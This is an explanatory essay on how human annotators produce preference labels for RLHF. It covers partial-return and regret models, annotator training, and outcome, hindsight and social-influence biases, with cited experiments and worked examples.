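Partial return = sum of the rewards along the path

Regret = best possible total from the start − (partial return + best possible total from the path's end)

Partial return is what the van has earned so far, while regret is how much worse its path has been than the best route it could have taken.

A van starts four moves from its destination. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the destination earns 50, so the best possible total is 50 − 4 = 46. On path A, the van drives three moves straight towards the destination. Its partial return is −3 and it can still earn 50 − 1 = 49, for a total of 46 and a regret of 0. On path B, it goes the other way to collect a 1-point coin, and after three moves it is five moves from the destination. Its partial return is −3 + 1 = −2, which is better than A's, but it can earn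 at most 50 − 5 = 45 more, for a total of 43 and a regret of 3.

Either number can replace quality in the Bradley–Terry formula. If people judge by partial return, they choose B with probability σ(−2 − (−3)) = σ(1), or 73%. If they judge by regret, they choose B with probability σ(0 − 3), or 5%. A developer who assumes that people judge by partial return when they judge by regret will draw the wrong conclusions about the rewards from their choices. Most RLHF work on agents assumes partial return. The distinction has mattered less for language models because most training treats a whole answer as a single step, but it could matter more as developers train them on long tasks.

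### Showing the number, training people, changing the question

In the first experiment, annotators saw the partial return of both paths, the regret of both paths, or no numbers while they labelled. The numbers were outcome information about the current pair, not feedback on earlier ones. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use them.

The second experiment is closer to outcome feedback. Annotators learned to calculate one of the two numbers and then practised on 18 pairs. On the last 12, they were told whether each choice was correct under the rule and why one path was better. They then labelled 50 new pairs without feedback. In a follow-up, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then gave labels in a space game with different rewards.

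The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage judgments by partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage judgments by regret.

The table shows how often labels matched a strict version of each rule, which always picks the path with the better number. The last column shows whether an algorithm that assumed the same rule recovered a good reward function more often from these labels than from the control labels.

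| Intervention | Target rule | Annotators (intervention / control) | Match in control group | Match after intervention | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Number shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
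| Training, then new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

All the changes in matching are statistically significant except the two small decreases. To judge the learned rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided the labels into training sets of various sizes, fitted a reward function to each and worked out the best way to act under it. They counted the resulting behaviour as near-optimal if its performance was at least 90% of the way from random behaviour to the best possible. The verdicts in the last column come from inspecting the resulting curves, not from a statistical test.

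A further follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, which made it possible to distinguish regret from a third rule based on the expected result of a path. Neither new question significantly improved how well labels matched the rule it was meant to encourage. The question meant to encourage the third rule instead moved labels significantly towards regret, so even people who study preference models can't reliably predict how a question will affect labels.

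### How far the experiments can be trusted

Differences in the pairs each group labelled may partly explain the large effect of showing the numbers. In some pairs, one van reached an end state, such as the destination, within three moves and the other didn't, which probably made the pair easy to judge. These pairs made up about 46% of the total for the group that saw partial return and 41% for the group that saw regret, but only 21% for the control group. The later experiments avoid this problem because every group labelled the same 500 pairs.

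In the training experiment, the researchers asked people who had learned partial return which path had the highest "score so far", but asked the control group which path they preferred. The results therefore combine the effects of instruction, practice, feedback and wording. No group practised without feedback, so the results don't show how much the feedback added.

The groups were also small, and the statistical tests treat each label as a separate observation, although each person gave 50. The p-values therefore make the results look more certain than they are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced people who failed comprehension or attention checks. They dropped 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people who remained may therefore have differed between groups more than they would have under random assignment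 alone.

Teaching people to label by regret changed their labels in the original game but not in the new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and people in the regret group did report more trouble focusing than those taught partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale). There was also less room for improvement, since the control labels already matched regret 73% of the time. The learned reward was still better, but if the labels didn't move closer to regret, it is hard to attribute this to the training. That is a reason to read the last column of the table cautiously.

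People don't always follow the number they are shown. Even in the first experiment, about a quarter of the labels went against it. In a smaller robotics study described in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total reward and could use it when they couldn't decide. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy. In *FARPLS* (2024), people who had extra information about the robot movements they were labelling were more consistent than people who used a basic interface (p = 0.0046), but, as with language-model answers, consistency doesn't show that they chose the better movement.

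### Conformity is not the same as less bias

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make labels fit the learning algorithm's assumptions, and they measured success by that fit. Whether the labels also became less biased depends on which rule people adopted. The experimenters had set the rewards, so the labels could be checked against them. Someone who always picks the path with less regret picks the better driving by those rewards. Training people to choose by regret, which raised the fit from 69% to 75%, can therefore count as reducing error.

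By contrast, training towards partial return intentionally introduced what is, by the standard of good driving, a systematic bias in favour of immediate rewards. In the worked example, it teaches people to prefer the van that drives away from its destination to collect a coin. The labels from this training fitted the regret rule worse than the control labels did.

On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), annotators who had learned the regret rule rated their agreement with it at 6.3 on average. Those who had learned the partial return rule applied it too, but their average agreement was 4.2, close to the midpoint.

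A deliberate distortion can still be useful if the algorithm accounts for it. If everyone judges by the score so far, and the algorithm is designed for that rule, it can in principle recover the true rewards and then plan ahead itself. However, training towards partial return produced a worse learned reward, even though matching rose by 22 points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse reward to a shortage of pairs in which one path ended early. Under that rule, the algorithm needs such pairs to work out the overall level of the rewards. The results improved when they added 50 artificial labels for these pairs.

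A short course of instruction and practice can change how people label, at least immediately afterwards, and the change can carry over to a new task. But people will also learn a bad rule, and their growing agreement with a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good. A developer who uses feedback to reduce bias toward long or flattering answers therefore can't rely on that agreement as evidence that the bias has fallen.

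### What annotators believe about the agent

Regret assumes that the agent will do as well as possible once the path ends, which is a strange assumption about a system still in training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people judge a path partly by what they think the agent is capable of. A short route along a cliff saves time for a car that drives perfectly, but a clumsy car that learns to take it may go over the edge. An annotator who overestimates the car will choose the cliff route and encourage behaviour that the car can't carry out.

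To see whether such beliefs affect labels, they randomly assigned people to watch a video of a simulated self-driving car that drove well, a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed legal driving on the same route, with one clip faster and the other more cautious.

People who had seen the crashes favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would favor the cautious clips more about 66% of the time, leaving ties aside. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, so the study doesn't show which video caused the difference.

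Dandekar and colleagues also discarded a lot of data. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and they then removed eight of those at random to make the groups equal. They kept only answers given with extremely high confidence. If a video also changed how confident people felt, this filter could have altered the comparison.

The videos gave opposite impressions of the car's ability, but everyone judged the same kind of clips. At most one video can have given an accurate impression of any particular car. The experiment therefore shows that evidence about an agent's performance can change preference labels, but not that it improves them. Dandekar and colleagues consider showing people such examples honest calibration, rather than manipulation, only if the examples represent how the agent really behaves.

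Their evidence that accurate beliefs help comes from mathematics and simulation. In a simplified setting without noise, they prove that a mistaken belief of size δ about the value of one action reduces the trained agent's total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can reduce total reward by up to 10 points. Errors about situations the agent rarely meets reduce it by much less.

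In the simulation, an agent crossed a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, and made random moves at a fixed rate. An artificial annotator chose between paths based on what it assumed that rate to be. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels based on the correct rate gave an average reward of −7.36, while labels based on a rate of zero gave −8.45. Labels based on the correct rate gave the best result in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, labels based on a rate of zero did better (3.11 against 1.47).

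Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators unselected examples of the current model's behaviour between rounds of labelling. This would be a form of outcome feedback, since earlier labels partly shape that behaviour. It might also tempt people to label strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people changed their answers when they believed those answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to instil a norm. An annotator who sees that the model has become long-winded might start choosing the shorter answer even when she thinks the longer one is better. That could correct the model, but her labels would no longer record which answer she prefers.

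### Why bare outcomes often teach little

Psychologists have studied learning from outcomes for decades, mostly with tasks very unlike chatbot conversations. In a typical cue-learning experiment, a participant sees several cues that imperfectly predict a number, estimates the number, and then learns its true value. After many cases, researchers compare the weight the participant gives each cue with the weight it should have. The b in the formula for biased labels is a weight of this kind, given to a cue that should have none.

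People often learn little from such outcomes, and seeing them can even make performance worse, as Hammond, Summers and Deane reported in 1973. People learn so little partly for statistical reasons. An annotator might prefer long, heavily commented programs even though they crash 40% of the time and short ones crash 30% of the time. If she sees how 20 of each turned out, there is about a 20% chance that the long ones crashed less often and about a 10% chance of a tie, so nearly a third of annotators in her position would see no reason to change their minds. With 200 of each, the chance that the long ones crashed less often falls below 2%, but few annotators will receive 400 results, let alone keep track of them.

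Even a representative sample of results doesn't show an annotator why a program failed. A program that crashed was also in a certain language, came with a confident explanation and perhaps answered an unusual request, and she can't tell from the crash which of these features to distrust. If she changes her approach after each bad result, she will mostly be reacting to chance. She may also see results only for the programs she chose, which creates further problems.

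In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into three parts. Task information describes how the cues relate to the true result, cognitive information describes how the person judging weighs the cues, and functional validity information describes how well that person's judgments track the result. The reviewers concluded that the benefit of cognitive feedback came mainly from task information. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 249 task environments from 86 articles, Karelaia and Hogarth also found that task information was the most effective form of feedback.

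For the annotator who likes long programs, bare outcome feedback would be a list of last week's crashes. Task information would be the finding, from thousands of results instead of her own few, that long programs crash more often than short ones. Cognitive information would be the fact that she chose the longer program in 70% of her comparisons. If she were told only this, she could overcorrect, because she wouldn't know what the right percentage was.

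This research predicts that annotators will learn more from an explanation than from a score. The practice sessions in the delivery game loosely fit that prediction, because people received a verdict and an explanation for every answer and rated the explanations as helpful. But cue-learning tasks usually have a few visible cues and an undisputed numerical answer. Pairs of chatbot answers have neither, and somebody has to discover how a feature relates to quality before they can tell annotators about it. Where people disagree about what counts as quality, the "task information" may be only the developer's taste.

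Seeing how earlier choices turned out can improve people's judgment under the right conditions. Kahneman and Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions when their environment is regular enough to predict and they get prompt, clear feedback over long practice. An annotator who runs each program right after choosing it comes closer to those conditions than one who learns months later how a user's career change went.

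### Training against named biases

Research on debiasing gives more reason to hope that feedback can help. In two experiments published in 2015, Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch an instructional video about biases. The game gave players practice and feedback on the biases they had shown. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot (seeing oneself as less biased than others), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character and neglecting their circumstances). The second covered anchoring, judging by resemblance to a stereotype, and assuming that others think as we do.

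A single session of the game reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately, and the reduction was still at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced bias by at least 19% at both points. These effects are large for one session, and they lasted longer than many annotation projects.

Personal feedback may explain why the game helped more than the video, but the two differ in other ways too, including how much the game demands of the player. The feedback also came with an explanation of each bias and how to avoid it, so it was closer to cognitive feedback than to outcome feedback alone. In that respect, the results are consistent with the cue-learning research.

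Testing people with questions like those in the training does not show whether they apply the lesson when nobody reminds them of it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) examined this in a field study of 290 graduate students, who received training that reduces confirmation bias in the laboratory. Course schedules determined whether students had the training before or after they worked on a business case. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody had told the students that it was related to bias. Students trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

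No one seems to have given annotators this training and then looked at their preference labels. Confirmation bias may well contribute to a preference for answers that agree with the reader, so it would be sensible to test training against it. This reason doesn't apply to a liking for length or neat formatting, which none of the six biases closely resembles. The game also depended on exercises in which the researchers knew what an unbiased answer would look like, and an annotation team would have to create similar exercises for its own task.

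### Test questions with known answers

Requesters on crowdsourcing platforms already give this kind of feedback by mixing questions with known answers into the work, telling workers when they get one wrong, and removing those who make too many mistakes. For preference labels, the test items could be pairs in which one answer contains a verified error. This feedback is quick and clear, and unlike a real-world outcome, it doesn't depend on luck.

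If accuracy rises after a platform introduces test questions, some workers may have learned from the feedback, or the platform may just have removed the worst workers. To separate these effects, a requester would have to give feedback to one random group and withhold it from another while applying the same removal rule to both.

Test questions can themselves bias labels. In 2010, Le, Edmonds, Hester and Biewald studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who judged how relevant search results were. After an initial training period, workers were given occasional test questions and told of their errors. The researchers varied how often each category was the correct answer in the training questions. This affected the workers' later labels. Individual precision and the accuracy of majority votes were both highest when the categories appeared equally often.

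A worker who is repeatedly told that the correct answer is "not relevant" can reasonably conclude that most results are not relevant, and will tend to choose that label when unsure. If every worker receives the same unbalanced training, the feedback turns what might have been random errors into a systematic bias toward "not relevant".

The same thing could easily happen with preference labels as with relevance categories. Suppose the longer answer is correct in 80% of a project's test pairs, perhaps because the writers put more work into the good answers. An annotator who ignores the content and always picks the longer answer will score 80% on average. Feedback will reinforce her habit and lead more careful colleagues to rely on length when they are unsure. Showing the correct answers equally often on the left and right would not help, because the longer answer would still usually be correct.

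A better set would balance the pairs so that the longer answer is correct in half of them, and would do the same for formatting, confidence and agreement with the user. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did something similar by including practice pairs in which the path with the higher score so far had less regret, pairs in which it had more, and pairs in which the scores were equal. An annotator who relied on the wrong number would therefore be told that some answers were wrong, which couldn't happen if both numbers always favoured the same path.

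## How outcome information creates new errors

Unlike the answer to a test question, the outcome of advice can depend on luck. A chatbot may sensibly recommend an operation that then fails, or recommend a reckless investment that makes money. Learning the result may make an annotator's label worse, because she may credit the advice for good luck or overestimate how foreseeable the result was. If she sees results only for the answers she chose, she may also keep false beliefs about the ones she rejected. The experiments on these errors come from general research on judgment, not from studies of preference labels.

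### A rare loss

Suppose two chatbots give a user financial advice. Following answer A gains 2 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1. Following answer B always gains 1, so B is better by 4.1 on average.

An annotator sees one outcome of each answer and picks the answer with the better outcome. Answer A gains 2 in 95% of cases, so she picks it 95% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to many such labels gives A a log-odds lead of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If annotators judged by expected value, with each unit of gain adding 1 to u, they would pick A only 2% of the time under the same formula.

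Every outcome in this example is accurate. The error arises because the label records which answer did better but not by how much, so a loss of 100 counts as one vote for B, just as a loss of 1 would. If annotators reported the amounts instead, A's average would approach −3.1 and B's would approach 1, so B would win. A five-point scale might not help. If a gain of 2 earns a rating of 5, a gain of 1 earns 4 and a loss of 100 earns 1, A would still win, with an average of 4.8 to B's 4.

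Hindsight simulation has the same problem if it shows annotators only one simulated outcome of a risky choice. The shopping experiments avoided it because chance didn't determine whether a television had the required feature.

### Judging a decision by its result

The annotator in this example may not know the odds, but people also judge decisions by their results when they do, an error called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to 20 undergraduates, who rated the quality of the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded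 and −0.05 if the man died. Over seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, ratings were 0.70 higher after a success.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, and those seven still showed the bias.

Students might reasonably have taken a patient's death as evidence that the physician had overlooked something, although the instructions told them to evaluate the decision itself. This explanation is less plausible for another experiment, on gambles, in which Baron and Hershey told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel determined every result and that the decision maker knew nothing they didn't. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

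Outcome bias can also make people trust the worse decision maker. In the last of their experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks on their behalf. A red card won $20 for each of them. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportions in the other. In two of the four conditions, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched. A black card suggests that the unknown deck is less than half red, so switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one. Yet when the classmate switched after a win and won again, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate switched after a loss and lost again, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

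In the best recent replication, which was much larger than the original, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*) gave the bypass case to 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. FORRT, an open-science organisation that tracks replications, lists no other replication of the experiment in its entry on *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

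Unlike the students, most of the online participants thought that outcomes should count, and their average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. Many paid annotators come from similar online pools, so a developer who tells them to ignore luck may be asking for something they consider wrong.

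Neither study had a group that saw no outcome, as Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge. Good and bad outcomes led to different ratings of the same decision, but without that comparison group, the results don't show how much either outcome changed the ratings.

### Overrating how foreseeable the result was

People who know what happened also tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other groups also read that a particular outcome had occurred, though in most cases it had not.

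English-speaking students who had read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had also read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than people who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, the average gap was still 9.2 points.

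The reported outcome also changed which evidence students considered important. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats. An annotator who knows that an answer's advice failed may similarly decide that a detail in the user's message was an obvious warning, and mark the answer down for missing it.

Replications of the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) reports a successful replication with 890 people, and FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* gives its average effect as 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference in their main comparisons among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024, but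 that study also looked at depressive symptoms and may have used the same participants.

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), a meta-analysis of 122 studies, suggests that hindsight bias has a modest effect. The overall correlation was 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The size of the effect depended on how familiar people were with the task and on the kind of outcome information they received.

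A typical hindsight effect would not reverse the ranking in the rare-loss example. Fischhoff calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. Suppose an annotator knew that A loses money 5% of the time. If she sees a gain and the odds she assigns to it double, she will think the risk of a loss was about 2.6%. That gives A an expected value of −0.7, still worse than B's. The perceived risk would have to fall below 1% for A to look better.

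If she sees the loss instead, the same doubling raises her estimate of the risk to about 9%. She might then penalise a chatbot that correctly told the user the risk was 5%, because the warning now looks too weak.

Hindsight bias can also weaken outcome feedback. An annotator who believes she would have predicted a program's crash sees little reason to change how she judges the next program. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes this failure to see how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence.

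### Seeing only what followed from the chosen option

When outcomes come from real use, an annotator often learns only about the answer she chose, because nobody acted on the other one. Einhorn and Hogarth explained in 1978 how this selective feedback can make poor judgment look good. An employer sees how the people he hired perform, but not how the people he rejected would have performed. If 80% of applicants would do well, an employer who hires at random will see about 80% of his choices succeed, and may take this as proof of his skill. An annotator who chooses programs by length could make the same mistake if most programs run correctly regardless of length.

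Selective feedback also corrects some false beliefs more readily than others. In 2005, Denrell modelled how people form impressions of each other. In the model, people keep meeting acquaintances they overrate, which gives them a chance to discover the mistake, but they avoid those they underrate and don't get that chance.

The same can happen with kinds of answers. Suppose that short programs run correctly 70% of the time and long ones 60%, but annotators usually choose long ones. Each annotator tries one short program and gives up on short programs if it crashes. Then 30% of them will go back to long programs and never learn that short ones work more often, so their errors will all favour length.

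People may cope with selective feedback better than this example suggests. Elwin and co-authors found in 2007 that learning from selective feedback did not impair people's performance in a simple decision task. Participants seemed to use their general knowledge of the task to fill in the results they hadn't seen. This works only if that knowledge is sound. For example, an annotator who expects short programs to crash may fill in crashes that would never have happened.

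Showing the annotator the outcomes of both options removes the selection effect, because she gets evidence about short programs whether or not she chooses them. She can also compare the two kinds of program directly.

Showing a labeler the outcome of the rejected option can also bias her. Baron and Hershey told people about a man who took a safe $200 instead of a gamble, and what the gamble would have paid. People rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and at 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

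Showing both outcomes also doesn't remove the effect of luck. In the rare-loss example, the annotator sees an outcome for each answer and still prefers A in 95% of her labels.

### Testing the remedies on the rare loss

One remedy is to show the annotator several sampled outcomes of each answer. Suppose she compares the averages. A single loss of 100 pulls A's average below B's unless she sees at least 102 outcomes of A. With a smaller sample of n outcomes, she favours A only if none of A's outcomes is a loss, which has probability 0.95^n.

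| Outcomes shown for each answer | Labels favouring A | A's fitted lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 77% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 36% | −0.6 |
| 50 | 8% | −2.5 |

Most labels favour B only when the annotator sees at least 14 outcomes. Rarer losses require larger samples. If A led to a ruinous loss once in 1,000 cases, the annotator would need to see nearly 700 outcomes to have an even chance of seeing that loss. Simulated outcomes are easier to collect in such numbers, but they won't help if the simulator never produces the loss.

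Showing the distribution works better here. An annotator who reads that A gains 2 in 95% of cases and loses 100 in the other 5% can work out the average and choose B every time. But for most advice, nobody knows these figures. People also don't always weigh probabilities correctly. Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who read the odds tended to choose as if rare events were more likely than they were, while people who learned from samples tended to choose as if they were less likely. Giving the rare loss too much weight still leads to the right choice here, but giving a rare gain too much weight would make a long-shot investment look too attractive.

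The distribution should appear without an actual result, because the people who rated the gambles knew the exact odds and a win still raised their ratings by about 10 points on the 60-point scale.

Annotators could instead judge the answers before they see any result. This independent first label can't contain outcome bias or hindsight bias about the current pair, but it also can't benefit from the outcome. If the annotator doesn't know about the 5% risk, she can only go by how the answers read, and A may sound better because it promises more. In the shopping study, people's immediate ratings barely distinguished a harmful chatbot from a much more useful one. In the rare-loss example, it is best to show the distribution before recording the label, and to reveal a result only afterward, if there is a reason to.

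Developers could also ask annotators separately how satisfied they are with the result and how good the advice was given what anyone could have known. A single vague question might mix the two. In the example, annotators would still be more satisfied with A 95% of the time, and they would rate B as the better advice only if they knew the odds and used them.

Rewording the question does not seem to be enough to remove outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked explicitly about the quality of the thinking and still found it. In one experiment, they also asked people to predict the physician's future competence, after making clear that the physician neither performed the operation nor chose who did. Both answers showed the bias, and people who showed more of it in one tended to show more in the other (a correlation of 0.85).

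Annotators might do better if they were prompted to think about the decision first. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and co-authors in which drawing attention to the decision makers' intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. For hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs suggest in *Hindsight Bias* (2012) that people be encouraged to consider other causal explanations for what happened. Neither prompt provides missing information about a risk, so an annotator who has seen only A's gain of 2 could follow both and still choose A.

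### When the outcome is the right standard

Sometimes an annotator should change her label because of an outcome. If a chatbot misstates a television's resolution, or a program crashes every time it runs on the user's input, a single observation is enough to justify the change because a repeat would give the same result.

Outcomes can also be fair evidence of a decision's quality when the decision maker knew more than the person judging. Baron and Hershey accept this, which is why they gave their participants all the relevant information. If a chatbot has read a long medical file and the annotator hasn't, a bad result is some evidence that the chatbot overlooked something in the file. That evidence is weaker if sound advice often ends badly in similar cases.

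An annotator can also use an outcome to estimate odds she doesn't know. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a type of investment fails 1% of the time or 20% of the time. After one failure, she should be 95% sure that the rate is 20%, since a failure is 20 times as likely at that rate. After one success, she should still think there is a 45% chance that the rate is 20%. She is right to react strongly to the failure, but wrong to treat the success as proof that the advice was safe.

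Finally, a developer may care about results, such as how much money users gain on average, rather than whether each piece of advice was reasonable. Outcomes are then the right standard even when they depend on luck, as long as the developer records how much each user gained or lost and collects enough outcomes to include the rare losses.

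## What other people's estimates can and cannot correct

Annotators can see their colleagues' answers as soon as they are given, whereas an outcome may take months to arrive. Sharing these answers may be an easy way to improve labels, especially as a group's average is often more accurate than most of its members. Experiments on numerical estimates are a good test of whether this removes a shared bias, because the researchers know the true value and can measure how far each person moves towards it. These experiments come from general research on judgment, in which people guess crime figures, city populations or the number of sweets in a jar, and none of them involves preference labels.

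### A group that moves towards its own average

Suppose a large group estimates a quantity whose true value is 100. Each person's first estimate has three parts:

estimate = truth + shared bias + individual error

The shared bias is 20 for everyone. Individual errors average out to zero and have a standard deviation, or spread, of 30. Everyone then sees the group mean and moves a fraction w of the way towards it:

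revised estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × group mean

Estimates above the mean fall and those below it rise. These changes cancel, so the mean stays at 120. Each estimate's distance from the mean is multiplied by 1 − w, so if w = 0.4, the spread falls from 30 to 18.

A typical person's error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, combines the bias and the spread. It is about 36 (√(20² + 30²)) before people see the mean and about 27 (√(20² + 18²)) afterwards. The last column of the table assumes that individual errors follow a bell curve.

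| Revisions | Group mean | Spread | Typical error | Estimates below the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 | 36 | 25% |
| One | 120 | 18 | 27 | 13% |
| Two | 120 | 11 | 23 | 3% |
| Very many | 120 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

After one revision, about 70% of people are closer to the truth than they were. The others are further away, including anyone who started at the right answer, 100, and moved to 108. The group also looks more reliable because its members agree more.

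A developer who averages everyone's estimates gets 120 whether or not people saw the mean. Seeing the mean helps each person by cancelling individual errors, which averaging would have cancelled anyway, but it doesn't reduce the error that everyone shares.

Most of the gain in accuracy also comes from the first revision. In groups of six, *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a median individual error of 11.9 on a 100-point scale before people saw each other's estimates, 10.0 after one revision and 9.8 after two.

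### More agreement without a better group estimate

The experiment that made researchers worry about social information fits this model well. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between answers, they saw the group's mean, everyone's individual estimates, or no information about the others' answers. Every group went through all three conditions, with different questions for each.

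Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread but did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also made people more confident. The estimates shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range, as in the last column of the table. Lorenz and colleagues counted how many of the 12 estimates were above the truth and how many below, and took the smaller number. Seeing other people's estimates lowered this number by about one.

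These groups had a shared bias to correct, since the geometric mean of their first estimates was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the guesses, which gives extreme ones less influence.

Farrell reanalysed the paper's data in 2011 and found that individual error had fallen, as the model predicts, although the word "undermine" in the title can suggest that people's answers got worse.

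### When more accurate people move less

A later and much larger experiment found that the group mean can improve too. Becker, Brackbill and Centola recruited 1,360 people online for *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes the results in detail. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered each question three times.

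In 13 groups of 40 people, each person saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and everyone had the same number of connections. Between the first and third answers, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group mean fell by 10%, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations. Little of this improvement came from revision alone. In eight control groups, where people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, individual error fell by only 3% and the accuracy of the group mean did not change significantly.

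If the 40 estimates were unbiased, chance errors would put their mean only about 0.13 standard deviations from the truth on average, so most of the initial 0.69 was probably shared bias. Social information therefore reduced shared bias here, but not by much. In the worked example, a 10% reduction would take the bias from 20 to 18.

The model can explain this improvement if w differs from person to person, because the moves towards the mean then no longer have to cancel:

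change in group mean = −Cov(w, first estimate)

The covariance is positive if people with higher estimates tend to move further. Suppose half the group starts at 90 and the other half at 150, which again gives a mean of 120 and a spread of 30. If everyone moves 40% of the way, the mean stays at 120. But suppose the more accurate half moves only 20% of the way, to 96, and the less accurate half moves 60%, to 132. The mean is then 114, and the bias falls from 20 to 14.

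If the people at 150 are the stubborn ones, the same percentages move the mean to 126, and social information makes the shared bias worse. This mechanism helps only if some people have less of the bias than others and are also harder to persuade.

Becker's participants met both conditions. People with larger initial errors made larger revisions (a correlation of 0.41). Some of this correlation was inevitable, because people whose guesses are further from the truth usually also see a larger gap between their guess and the average on the screen. The correlation was still 0.25 with the size of that gap held constant. The group mean also improved more on questions where the correlation was stronger.

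The tendency was weak, though. On Becker's fitted line, a perfectly accurate person gives other people's estimates a weight of 0.26, and that weight rises by only 0.05 for each unit of error. On the counting questions, one unit of error means being wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

Another 13 groups had one central person with far more connections than anyone else. The researchers chose this person at random, so the extra influence did not depend on knowledge. When the central person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group mean fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. Across all the questions, the group mean did not reliably improve.

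Two other papers propose deliberately using differences between people. Social influence concentrates a group's answers around its biased estimate, so *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* suggests using people's resistance to influence to find a better one. *The Wisdom of the Network (2018)* reports two experiments, with 719 and 702 people, on whether groups benefit when members can change whom they follow. In one, the researchers also varied how much performance feedback people got. Such feedback could help people find the accurate members, but it requires questions with known answers.

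### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

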